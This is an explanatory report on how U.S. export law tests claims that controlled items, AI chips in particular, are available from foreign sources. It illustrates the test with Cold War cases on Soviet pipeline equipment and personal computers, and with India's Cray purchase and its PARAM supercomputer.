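# Foreign availability claims in AI chip export policy

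## What a foreign availability claim is and how U.S. law tests it

Export controls are laws that restrict the sale of goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. Governments use them chiefly to keep militarily useful items from rival armed forces, but also to slow the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to pressure governments that abuse human rights, and to honor agreements with allies. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons exports, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. These include many machine tools and computers, as well as AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models.

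BIS lists the items it controls on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, a technical description, and one or more reasons for control, such as national security, regional stability or anti-terrorism. The reason for control and the destination determine whether an exporter needs a license. BIS announces the policy it will use to review license applications. Under a "presumption of denial," the exporter should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign firms that face extra license requirements. Its foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. In 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS widened that rule to cover any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to make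 chips for the Chinese electronics company Huawei.

One country's export control does little if its allies sell the same goods. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc and China through the Coordinating Committee, or COCOM, which lasted until 1994. Any member could block another member's sale of a listed item. The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded COCOM in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods and report some of their sales to one another, but each government makes its own licensing decisions and cannot block another's sales.

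A foreign availability claim is the argument that an export control is pointless because the target country can make the same item itself or buy it from someone else. If that is true, American firms lose sales and the control denies the target nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* states that controls on items that foreigners also sell may be ineffective and may put U.S. firms at a disadvantage. The claim usually comes from exporters with sales at stake, so although it should not be dismissed for that reason, it needs a test that does not depend on the exporter's word.

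### The four criteria

Congress wrote such a test into the Export Administration Act of 1979, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries it out under Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. Legally, foreign availability exists when the Secretary of Commerce determines that an item meets four criteria: it is available-in-fact, comes from a non-U.S. source, is available in sufficient quantity, and is of comparable quality.

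An item is available-in-fact to a country if someone makes it there or if the country can obtain it from a third country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance*, an item ordinarily does not count as available if it comes under license from a member of a multilateral control regime, since that government could refuse the sale. The foreign direct product rule similarly limits third-country supply, because the target country cannot buy freely from the foreign factories that the rule covers.

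A non-U.S. source is a person outside the jurisdiction of the United States. Because the test is the maker's location, a foreign product can qualify even if it contains American technology, although BIS asks claimants how much the product depends on U.S. technology and which U.S.-controlled parts it contains. BIS also asks for the names of foreign manufacturers, so Nvidia chips smuggled into China would be weak evidence, since they show that the export control is being evaded but not that anyone else can make the chip.

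To be of comparable quality, a foreign item must have the characteristics that the control list specifies and be similar to the American item in "key characteristics". These include function, technological approach, performance thresholds, maintainability, service life and any other attribute that BIS considers relevant to the purpose of the control. A foreign product that matches the American one on a data sheet but breaks down twice as often could therefore fail this test.

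Sufficient quantity is the criterion that matters most in the AI chip dispute. In general, it means enough of the item to make the U.S. control "ineffective in achieving its purpose". For controlled countries, including China, BIS defines it more specifically as "the quantity that meets the military needs of that country", so that American exports would make no significant contribution to the country's military potential. The definition does not consider the country's total demand for the item.

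Suppose a country's factories make 500,000 AI chips a year, its companies would buy two million, and its armed forces need 50,000. The quantity is sufficient under Part 768 because the government can serve the armed forces first, so an exporter could win on this point even though most of the companies' demand would go unmet.

The rule made sense for the goods Congress had in mind in 1979, but it fits AI chips badly because the controls on them have a wider aim. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest rule, describes the long-term effort as one to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use for frontier AI models, "for military and civilian purposes". Under that aim, the shortfall of 1.5 million chips in the example is what the control is meant to produce. A defender of the military test could reply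 that civilian and military needs overlap, since China's policy of military-civil fusion seeks to turn commercial advances to military use, and a commercial AI laboratory's chips might then count as a military need. Part 768 has no formula for settling this. BIS has to ask the Defense Department, the State Department and other agencies for an analysis of the target's military needs, and the answer depends on what the analysts count as a military need.

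### How a claim moves through BIS

Three parties can start the procedure. Any outside party, usually an exporter, may file a submission at any time asking BIS to remove a control. A Technical Advisory Committee, which advises the Commerce Department on a particular technology, may certify foreign availability, but only to controlled countries. The Secretary of Commerce may also open an assessment without a request.

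An exporter whose license application BIS has refused can make a narrower claim by asking BIS within 90 days to approve that one sale on grounds of foreign availability. Approval covers only the items, countries and quantities on the application. BIS guards against exporters winning one small approval after another until the target has everything the control was meant to deny. The Secretary will not approve a sale that would by itself make the control ineffective.

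Claimants must support a submission with "reasonable evidence", meaning relevant, credible information. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists evidence that has helped in past cases in *Evidence of Foreign Availability*, and warns that a single document seldom satisfies a criterion.

| Criterion | Examples of evidence that BIS accepts |
|---|---|
| Available-in-fact | Sales receipts, shipping documents, a trade-fair exhibit, an eyewitness report of the item in operation |
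| Non-U.S. source | Names and addresses of foreign manufacturers, a schematic showing where the components come from |
| Sufficient quantity | Proof of serial production, inventories, excess factory capacity, an expert estimate of the country's needs |
| Comparable quality | A sample, operating manuals, a comparison by a Western producer or an independent laboratory, users' records |

A catalogue or trade-fair stand is weak evidence of foreign availability because it shows that a company wants to sell a product, but not that its factory can fill an order. To judge quantity, BIS looks for production runs, stocks and monthly output, the figures a foreign company or government is most likely to hide or inflate.

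Once BIS has enough evidence to believe that foreign availability may exist, it opens an assessment and publishes a notice in the Federal Register. It must notify the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies, which must provide relevant information. BIS also gathers evidence from industry, foreign governments, classified databases and trade fairs. Other agencies may review the drafts. BIS then recommends a finding to the Secretary of Commerce, who makes the decision.

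The Secretary has four months from the opening of an assessment to decide on a claimant's submission and five months to publish the result, though the agency's advice to exporters gives only the five-month limit. The clock starts only when BIS accepts the claimant's evidence, so the wait can be longer. The limit for a committee's certification is 90 days, and assessments that the Secretary opens have no deadline. BIS last took a Chinese case through the procedure in 2014 and 2015, when it examined etching machines, which carve circuits into silicon.

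A negative finding leaves the control in place, and the claimant may appeal. A positive finding obliges the Secretary to lift the national security control or approve the license, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse the license or the President intervenes. Lifting the control on an item, such as a chip, also lifts it on similar but less capable items.

The President can keep a control in place despite a finding of foreign availability by issuing a National Security Override. The President must decide that removing the control would harm national security, and the government must publish its reasons and an estimate of the economic cost. Nobody can appeal the decision. An override lasts six months, and the President can extend it by up to twelve more. During that time, the government must negotiate with the supplying country to cut off the supply, and if the negotiations fail,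 BIS must remove the license requirement. This process suits cases where a friendly country is selling to an adversary and the U.S. can persuade it to stop. If China makes the item itself, the U.S. would have to persuade China to stop supplying its own market, and the override would only delay the end of the control by six to eighteen months.

### The parts of an AI chip and how BIS measures them

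Whether this procedure applies to AI chips depends on their entry in the control list, which is hard to understand without knowing what such a chip contains. The die, a piece of silicon cut from a larger disc called a wafer, does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips beside the die that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Packaging joins these components, often with more than one die in the same unit. Advanced packaging can partly make up for older manufacturing methods, because a firm can group several less advanced dies to do the work of one better die.

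Making AI chips requires all three, and the scarcest limits a country's output. A factory with plenty of dies but no HBM can't finish any AI chips. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts regard HBM as a key chokepoint for China, including for Huawei's Ascend series, the best-known Chinese AI chips. So even if China can make the die, it may not be able to make the finished chip in sufficient quantity.

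BIS controls AI chips under entry 3A090, and its main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP). The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic calculation of AI models. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Longer numbers are more precise but take more work to multiply, so multiplying by bit length makes chips that do many rough calculations comparable to chips that do fewer precise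 ones.

In BIS's example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest result.

The figure 4,800 is also the TPP threshold for the strictest part of the entry. Below it, BIS looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced dies in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under the strictest part if its density is 5.92 or more. BIS adopted the density measure in 2023, after Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just under the earlier limits. HBM sold separately has its own paragraph in the entry, which sets a limit on bandwidth per unit of area.

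TPP measures peak arithmetic performance but not how fast memory can supply the numbers, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also uses memory bandwidth in its newer rules. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, sets ceilings of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth. The same caution applies to judging comparable quality, because two chips with equal TPP can perform very differently on a real AI model, and the gap widens when thousands of them have to work together.

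### Why the procedure does not reach AI chips

Part 768 applies "only to the extent that items are controlled for national security purposes". The version of entry 3A090 that BIS published in February 2025 lists only regional stability and anti-terrorism as reasons for control, not national security. In January 2026, BIS moved H200-class chips to case-by-case review for sale to China by amending the regional stability section of its regulations.

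The distinction is one of legal category, since BIS justifies all its chip rules on national security grounds, but the category determines which procedure applies. An exporter who argues in a submission that Huawei's chips make the control on an Nvidia chip pointless has no right under Part 768 to an assessment, a deadline or an appeal.

In October 2023, BIS added paragraphs to nine other entries on the list to cover products that match the performance limits for AI chips (Federal Register, 2023). Some of those entries have their own national security control, so an exporter could in principle file a claim about a product there. The exporter would gain little, because a positive finding removes the national security control but leaves the regional stability control in place. BIS may consider what a finding implies for its other controls, but Part 768 doesn't require it to act.

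The procedure has also outlasted the law it was written under. The Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed in 2001, and successive presidents kept its licensing system running under emergency powers, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2017) explains. In 2018 Congress replaced the act with the Export Control Reform Act and repealed most of the old statute, including the sections behind Part 768. Part 768 itself was still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, in June 2026, and its list of controlled countries still included Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all NATO members. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) amended ten parts of the bureau's regulations in November 2026, but not Part 768.

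The 2018 Act states a principle about foreign availability but sets no procedure for testing it. In its statement of policy, which appears in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, Congress declared that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective in keeping those items from buyers, and that the government should limit such controls to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. The passage does not define "widely available," set criteria for quantity or quality, or give exporters a way to force a decision. Congress used stronger language in the 1979 Act, as the U.S. Code printed it in 2014, calling foreign availability to controlled countries "a fundamental concern" that the United States should eliminate through negotiations.

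A small part of the old test survives in the chip rules. Under a section on items for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories, BIS reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made item outside that section's license requirements "performs the same function". This standard is looser than Part 768 because it has no quantity requirement, and it has less effect because the exporter still needs a license.

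Officials deciding on AI chip exports therefore often hear foreign availability claims from companies, members of Congress and analysts, but have no fixed standard of proof for weighing them. The four criteria are still a useful checklist for breaking a claim like "China can make its own" into questions that can be answered with evidence: which chip it is, who makes it, how many are available, and how good they are.

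### Available now, available soon, and available because of the control

Even careful use of the criteria can go wrong if people confuse different claims. "China will get these chips anyway" may mean that China has enough comparable chips today, that it will have them within a few years, or that the control is causing China to build the industry that will supply them. Each claim requires different evidence and supports a different policy.

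The claim that China has enough chips now is about existing production, and it is the only version of the foreign availability claim that Part 768 fully covers. An investigator can in principle check it by counting and testing chips. If it is true, the control has already failed and there is little to lose by lifting it.

The claim that China will soon have enough chips is a forecast that depends on factories still under construction, yields (the share of dies that work) and the supply of HBM. Under Part 768, excess factory capacity counts as evidence, and BIS can reopen an earlier finding when conditions change, but a prediction alone does not establish availability. Even if the prediction is correct, the control may still be useful. If it delays a rival by three years, its value depends on whether that time is worth the lost sales. A forecast of "soon" should include a date and a quantity.

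The claim that a control will create a rival supplier is causal, so testing it requires a comparison with an unobservable world in which American chips had stayed on sale. Chinese firms would have tried to replace imports in that world too. In 2014, four years before Washington began its present series of controls, the Chinese government set a goal of building a world-leading chip industry by 2030. The Congressional Research Service reports the argument that controls encourage indigenization, the replacement of imported technology with a country's own, but also notes that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance. The controls therefore did not give China the idea of replacing imports, but they may have brought Huawei customers and money that it would otherwise have had to compete with Nvidia for.

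The claim that export bans strengthen Chinese chipmakers is hard to reconcile with the claim that China already has enough chips. If comparable chips were plentiful in China, losing Nvidia's would do little to push Chinese companies toward domestic suppliers. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported in November 2026 that new American rules were deepening a chip shortage in China, that Tencent and Alibaba were warning of delays, and that firms were turning to homegrown alternatives. The shortage is evidence against the claim that China has enough chips now. The turn to domestic suppliers is what the first claim predicts, but much more evidence would be needed to show that those suppliers will end up stronger than they would have been without the export controls.

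## Pipelayers and personal computers: claims tested during the Cold War

The trade disputes of the Cold War are over, so exporters' complaints about controls can now be checked. Between 1978 and 1983, Caterpillar lost most of its Soviet market for pipeline machinery to a Japanese rival, when the Commerce Department had almost no means of testing the company's claim of foreign availability. In 1989, Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher used the foreign availability procedure to free a whole class of personal computers from controls over the Defense Department's objections. Between these two cases, Congress made foreign availability a legal test, and the Commerce Department found it hard to run.

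### Caterpillar, Komatsu and the Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry West Siberian gas to Western Europe. West European banks and firms supplied nearly all of the credit and equipment, because their governments wanted the gas as an alternative to OPEC oil and wanted the export orders at least as much. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, identified only two kinds of American equipment that mattered to the project, pipelayers and turbine blades. A pipelayer is a tractor with a crane arm on its side that lowers pipe into a trench. The blades were for the 25-megawatt turbines in the compressor stations, which push the gas along the line.

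President Carter had put controls on some oil and gas equipment in 1978 in response to the Soviet treatment of dissidents. Caterpillar said that until then it had 85 percent of the Soviet market for pipelayers and Komatsu, a Japanese firm, had 15 percent. Caterpillar kept bidding under the new rules. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan may block US firms from aiding on key Soviet pipeline project* reported in January 1981 that the company believed it had permission for an $80 million sale, and that its officials thought more than $1 billion in business could follow.

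Commerce officials told Caterpillar on December 9, 1981 that they had approved the export of 200 pipelayers. Four days later, before they had issued the paper license, the Polish government declared martial law. President Reagan held Moscow responsible and stopped all licenses for oil and gas equipment bound for the Soviet Union, and the sale collapsed. "If you can't buy from Caterpillar, you simply buy from Komatsu," a company spokesman complained in the Multinational Monitor (1982).

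By the four criteria that the Commerce Department later adopted, the spokesman had a good case. Pipelayers were available-in-fact, since Komatsu was already selling them to the Soviet Union. Komatsu was a non-U.S. source, and although Japan belonged to COCOM, the allies were still discussing in 1983 whether to add oil and gas equipment to the COCOM list. Quality is harder to judge. Soviet buyers had preferred Caterpillar by more than five to one, which suggests that Komatsu's machine was their second choice. In March 1983, however, they ordered 500 pipelayers from Komatsu for $210 million, or $420,000 each. The price in the contract Caterpillar lost was $400,000 each, so Komatsu's machine was not a cheap substitute.

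The claim was weakest on quantity when the spokesman made it. Komatsu, with 15 percent of the market, probably could not have replaced Caterpillar at once, and OTA found that it had added capacity to meet Soviet demand for a reliable supplier. Caterpillar said that by 1983 the two companies had exactly swapped market shares. These figures come from Caterpillar, which had a grievance, and Komatsu's aggressive pricing and credit terms also helped it gain business. But Reagan had lifted the ban four months before the Soviet order for 500 machines, so the losses that the ban started for Caterpillar continued after it ended.

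### European turbines with American rotors

The foreign availability claim for turbines was different because the foreign product contained American parts. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that General Electric (GE) held the patents on the rotors for the compressors that West European companies were to supply, and that Reagan's order blocked GE from exporting the rotors. British, French, Italian and West German firms had already signed contracts to supply turbines that used GE rotors and blades.

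Under the December 1981 order, a foreign subsidiary or licensee of an American company could still sell to the Soviet Union if the product contained no American components or materials and the maker had not used American technology exported after August 1, 1978. A licensee that had received its designs before that date could in principle have kept making the parts. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to all foreign subsidiaries and licensees, including those with contracts already signed.

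The foreign ministers of the European Economic Community declared the extension a violation of international law, the French and British governments told their companies to ignore it, and Italy announced that its contracts would stand. Dresser France, a subsidiary of an American company, shipped three compressors on August 26. The Commerce Department cut off firms that defied the extension from American goods and technology, at first from all of them and later only from those related to oil and gas. Reagan dropped the sanctions in November, after the allies agreed to joint studies of East-West trade.

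The shipments are good evidence that European governments would defy Washington, but poor evidence that European firms could build these turbines without GE's parts or designs. The claim that they could was weak. Under the Commerce Department's 1985 rules, a foreign product met the origin criterion only if it was not subject to U.S. export or re-export controls, according to *Export Controls* (1988), an audit for Congress by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). A turbine with a GE rotor would not have met this criterion. The American government had leverage over the turbines, but lost it by trying to use it without its allies' consent.

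The Reagan administration said the sanctions slowed the pipeline, and some intelligence supported that claim, but it remained in dispute. OTA answered that large Soviet projects usually ran late anyway, which made the effect of the sanctions very hard to isolate. It added that a late pipeline would not necessarily delay gas deliveries, because existing lines had spare capacity. The government estimated American firms' lost exports from the original sanctions at $300 million to $600 million over three years.

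The Reagan administration accepted the same argument from farmers that it rejected from Caterpillar. In 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter withheld 17 million tons of grain that the Soviet Union had expected to buy. Argentina refused to join the embargo, and other exporters sold more than Washington had hoped. OTA calculated that the Soviet Union replaced about half of the missing grain in the first half of the year and virtually all of it in the second. In January 1982, a month after Reagan stopped the pipelayer exports, his officials told Congress that they had rejected a new grain embargo because Moscow could buy grain elsewhere. Europeans called this hypocrisy, since the United States was protecting its best export while asking them to give up theirs.

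Manufactured goods followed a similar pattern, with more delay. According to an inter-agency paper in the CIA's *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation*, French and German firms replaced the American steel mill and aluminum smelter exports that Washington blocked in 1980. When the government stopped the American company Ingersoll-Rand from selling an assembly line for truck engines to the Soviet Kama River plant, the Soviet Union turned to Comau, a division of Fiat. The Reagan administration maintained that the refusal had greatly delayed the expansion of engine production. It could have done so even though the Soviet Union found another supplier, because finding one and waiting for delivery takes time.

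### Congress writes the test into law

Until the early 1970s, the government could control an item whether or not other countries sold it. In 1977 Congress told the President not to control items available from other countries unless national security required it. The instruction had little effect because, as GAO pointed out in 1979, nobody had the job of finding out what was available.

The Export Administration Act of 1979 directed the Secretary of Commerce to build a permanent capacity for reviewing foreign availability. It also separated national security controls from foreign policy controls and left the President wide freedom over the latter, provided he consulted industry and considered a list of criteria. The pipeline sanctions were foreign policy controls, so Caterpillar could point to Komatsu as an alternative supplier but had no official finding of foreign availability to rely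 on.

The 1979 provision was barely used. OTA found three employees working on foreign availability in 1983 and few licenses granted on those grounds. The Commerce Department had hired a contractor to work out what data it needed, but the study would not be finished until after the act was due to expire. The act did not define comparable quality. Senator Jake Garn, who thought the department favored trade too much to police it, proposed a strict definition that covered cost, reliability, spare parts, durability and the spoilage rate of the goods a machine produced.

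OTA saw a deeper problem in collecting the evidence. Most of the information an investigator would want about a foreign product belongs to private firms abroad, many of them in allied countries, and gathering it could amount to industrial espionage against allies. OTA had already warned in 1981 that the work would be "expensive, time-consuming, and perhaps intrusive".

Congress tried again in the Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985. It made the small foreign availability division an office, ordered the Secretary to publish rules for its decisions, and set the 90-day limit for acting on an advisory committee's certification. The law also listed kinds of evidence the department could accept, including manufacturers' brochures. The office opened in November 1985, and the four criteria appeared in its regulations the next month. By May 1987 it had 19 people and a budget of about $1.2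 million.

The sponsors of the 1985 amendments wanted fewer products under control. In March 1987, GAO told Congress that this had not happened.

### How often assessments led to decontrol

Through July 1987 the Commerce Department had begun 35 formal assessments and published decisions on nine of them.

| Outcome | Cases | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce found foreign availability and lifted the control | 2 | Automatic wafer saws; a type of infrared laser detector |
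| Commerce ruled that exporters already needed no license | 3 | Floppy disks; two kinds of spectrometer |
| Commerce found no foreign availability and kept the control | 4 | A chipmaking machine; Winchester disk drives; aerial film; digital office switchboards |

Two of the nine decided claims succeeded, but this record made foreign availability look rarer than the Commerce Department's own analysts thought it was. In ten of the pending cases, the Defense Department had sent its comments but Commerce had not yet published a decision, and GAO found that Commerce had initially reached a positive conclusion in all ten. One had waited more than three years after Defense replied, and two others more than two. Defense often disputed positive findings and had never opposed a negative one, so claims that Commerce initially accepted tended to stall.

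The nine finished cases took an average of 16 months, although the standard was 90 days. Much of that time was spent gathering evidence, because the foreign manufacturer and the Soviet buyer, who knew the most, had no reason to help. The rest was spent on disputes between the Commerce and Defense departments. Defense wanted copies of Commerce's files. Commerce would not photocopy them but offered to let Defense staff read them at its offices. Defense said it did not have enough people to do that. Commerce complained that Defense had never volunteered any information and had refused specific requests.

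Neither side had strong evidence. GAO examined two cases that Defense had disputed and judged Defense's evidence "generally inconclusive" because it rested mainly on what the department's engineers and consultants knew. GAO thought Commerce's analysts had probably used the evidence realistically available, but it did not rule on whether their conclusions were right. It also found that they assumed a foreign product contained no controlled American parts unless there was clear evidence otherwise. This assumption favored the exporter on the criterion that European turbines would have failed.

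American diplomats had fought in COCOM to put many of these items on the common list. Defense made the serious argument that if Washington then asked to remove one because of foreign availability, the other members would wonder why it had wanted the control at all. Defense also argued that a country with its own COCOM-style controls should not count as a source, because it had agreed not to sell to the Soviet bloc.

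In June 1987, Reagan ended part of the deadlock by declining to issue the national security overrides that Defense had requested for jig grinders (precision machine tools), wire bonders (which connect chips to their packages) and 16-bit microcomputers. Commerce published its findings on the grinders and bonders later that year and lifted the controls on some models for sales to friendly countries. In October, COCOM allowed sales of the microcomputers to the Soviet bloc.

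*Balancing the National Interest*, a February 1987 study by the National Academy of Sciences, had reached a similar conclusion. Commerce officials told GAO that the study had specifically criticized the lack of legal deadlines, which left them unable to hurry other agencies. The Academy also estimated that export controls as a whole cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year. Kuttner cited that figure in *Export Controls*, a paper for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group, to argue that denied licenses often simply gave the business to foreign competitors. The House and the Senate took up the complaint about delays in 1987, passing bills that would have ended the license requirement if Commerce missed a deadline of 180 or 120 days.

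### Mosbacher frees the AT-class computer

The machines that COCOM released from control in 1987 were soon outdated. By 1989 the ordinary office computer was the IBM AT or one of its many copies, usually built around Intel's 80286 processor. Exporters still needed a special license to sell one, even to a non-communist country. American makers argued that Asian firms under few or no controls were already selling such machines to the Soviet bloc. The Defense Department opposed any relaxation throughout an 18-month inter-agency review.

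On July 18, 1989, Mosbacher announced that the Commerce Department would drop the license requirement for sales to non-communist countries and ask COCOM to allow sales to the Soviet bloc. He used a finding of foreign availability, which the Secretary of Commerce could make alone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Raps Easing of Computer Curbs to Soviets* (1989), officials said that a formal policy change would have needed the Pentagon's approval. The finding was a judgment about the world market, but it also let Mosbacher avoid a Pentagon veto.

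Mosbacher's evidence was a count of 70 vendors in 11 countries outside COCOM, according to Physics Today's *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports*. The article also reported that the Soviet bloc had obtained machines from Taiwan, India, Brazil and China. Workers in Hungary and Czechoslovakia were already assembling such computers. Michael Liikala, a Commerce Department official, called it "silly" to recommend against American sales to Eastern Europe when factories there were making the same thing.

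Defense Secretary Richard Cheney called in reporters the next day and said the computers would give the Soviet bloc "significant capabilities they do not now possess". Present and former Pentagon officials said the Soviet military could link many machines into networks to improve its research, logistics and communications, and use them to design better computers. President Bush supported Mosbacher.

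Cheney and Mosbacher were answering different questions. A personal computer can be useful to an army and also be on sale in Taipei, in which case an American ban takes nothing from the army. Their positions conflict only on quantity. If the Soviet bloc could buy enough foreign machines for its military needs, American ones would add little, but if it could buy only a few, Cheney was right that large numbers of American machines would give it something new.

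Mosbacher's evidence was thinner on that point than on the others. The count of seventy vendors doesn't show how many computers they could deliver to Moscow. The Soviet Union had only about 300,000 personal computers, against a potential market of 20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. PC Makers See No Immediate Surge in Soviet Bloc Sales*. Steven Popper, an economist at RAND, said there that the Soviet Union had tried to build its own personal computer industry with little success. But he also said that it had been able to get AT-type machines, and that paying for them was a problem in itself. A shortage of Western currency limited purchases from Taiwan as well as from IBM, so the small number of machines in the country was weak evidence that the ban was working.

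The remaining criteria were easier to meet. Purchases and assembly inside the bloc showed that the machines were available-in-fact. They were comparable in quality almost by definition, since makers of AT clones set out to copy the IBM machine. The origin of the clones was less clear than the vendors' locations suggested, because many clones presumably contained Intel processors. There were enough clone makers that the claim did not depend on smuggled American machines, such as the workstations that, according to *Physics Today*, a Belgian distributor moved through Vienna toward a Soviet bloc country in 1986.

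COCOM then went further than Mosbacher had. The United States had been the only member to object to sales of these computers, and some European governments wanted a much broader release. Mosbacher's July order had left out laptops at the Pentagon's insistence. *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold* (Lachica, 1989) reported that the final order, which took effect on August 15, included laptops and a more capable IBM desktop, the PS/2 Model 50. Exporters had to ship complete systems so that buyers could not strip them for parts, and military models and certain graphics workstations remained controlled. Ed Black of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said in *PC Glasnost* (Kelley, 1989) that the government should have acted much sooner and freed more powerful machines.

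Later events partly supported the Commerce Department. American manufacturers expected no sudden surge in sales, and Cliff Lindsey of the research firm Dataquest predicted that Western sales to the Soviet Union would double from a low base. In the summer of 1990 COCOM relaxed its rules on most computers up to the next generation, built on Intel's 80386, although Kuttner noted some exceptions. That decision gives Mosbacher only limited support, because the Cold War was ending and the allies were also loosening controls on telecommunications equipment and machine tools. The end of the Cold War also meant that nobody could learn whether the computers would have strengthened the Soviet military, as Cheney feared.

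The National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, had urged the government in December 1988 to free most computers and keep controls on supercomputers "of compelling military importance", advice that influenced Mosbacher, according to Commerce Department sources. The *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991), an appendix to the National Academies' study *Finding Common Ground*, emphasized controllability, meaning how far a government can keep a product from a buyer given the product's size, price and number of sellers. The subpanel argued that controls on products no government can contain hurt American companies abroad and weaken the credibility of the controls that could work. By that standard, the AT clone was uncontrollable well before Mosbacher's finding. The pipelayer was large and had very few makers, but the ban on it failed because one of them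 was in Japan.

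## India's supercomputers: a refusal followed by home-built machines

Supercomputers, which the National Research Council wanted to keep under export control, were much rarer than office computers. In March 1987 the world had about 300 modern supercomputer installations, all in North America, Western Europe and Japan, according to a Reuters report in Sikh Heritage Education (1987). India was then trying to buy a supercomputer. Its dealings with the United States eventually led Cray Research, the leading maker of supercomputers, to complain that the American government had created a foreign rival, whereas Caterpillar had complained about one that already existed.

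### The Cray India asked for and the Cray it got

The Indian government wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. In December 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported that such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Less powerful computers took more than 150 hours, so over half of the ten days would have passed before the forecast was ready.

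India asked for a Cray X-MP/24, a two-processor machine. American officials knew that India could also use it to design nuclear weapons and break codes. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and its main arms supplier was the Soviet Union. After a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986. The Americans had reportedly dropped their demands to run the computer themselves and make surprise inspections.

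Japan was the obvious alternative supplier, and Indian officials showed interest in a Japanese model. But the American and Japanese governments had agreed in November 1986 on ground rules for competing over the sale, which made a Japanese machine a weaker alternative than Komatsu's pipelayers had been. Washington soon complained, however, that the Japanese were not following the rules.

President Reagan approved a supercomputer sale in a letter to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi, which the American ambassador delivered on March 25, 1987 (National Security Archive, 1987). The two governments still disagreed about which model India would get. In October, days before Gandhi visited Washington, India settled for the one-processor X-MP/14 at $20 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, Cray had previously sold that model only to America's Western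 allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company.

A minister, Natwar Singh, defended the purchase in the upper house of parliament the next month. The Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987) records his answer that Washington considered the X-MP/24 not "releasable", but that the X-MP/14 met India's needs and used identical processors. He added that the two governments would consult regularly so that American supercomputer exports reflected "India's increasing capability". The phrase is vague, but it suggests that India could expect better machines as its capability grew. Gandhi was less satisfied. In his reply to Reagan, also in the National Security Archive (1987), he hoped for a quick upgrade "to fully meet our requirements".

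The United States refused India one model and sold it another. Later Indian accounts often leave out the sale. For example, Kuvelkar (2019), a director of the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), states in the presentation *Supercomputing in India* that the United States denied India a supercomputer. In practice, some Indian laboratories were denied one. According to Martin and Raghuram, in *Fray over Cray*, the X-MP/14 went to the national weather forecasting center, where it stayed under direct American security until 1994, and Washington barred its use in space and nuclear research. In 1992 the Times of India reported that the center had turned away engineers who wanted to run calculations for a combat aircraft and missiles.

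### How C-DAC built a supercomputer from imported chips

A Cray got its speed from one or a few extremely fast processors of Cray's own design, which Indian engineers could not copy. By the mid-1980s, the alternative was a parallel computer, which divides a problem among many cheap processors that work at the same time and exchange results. The main difficulties are connecting the processors and writing programs that keep them all busy.

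The Indian government set up C-DAC in August 1988 to build a supercomputer. Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* gives C-DAC's first budget as 375 million rupees, about $12 million, for three years. The target was a peak speed of 1,000 MFLOPS, or a billion floating-point operations a second. India's existing mainframes and smaller machines peaked below 10 MFLOPS.

C-DAC took a 64-processor prototype to a conference in Zurich in 1990 and delivered the full 256-processor machine, the PARAM 8000, in the summer of 1991 (July according to Kuvelkar, August according to Patnaik). Popular accounts, such as The Better India's, say that C-DAC's founding director, Vijay Bhatkar, promised the prime minister that the whole effort would cost less than a Cray. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) put the cost at 370 million rupees, compared with up to 300 million for an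 advanced Cray, though the money also paid for a 200-person research institution.

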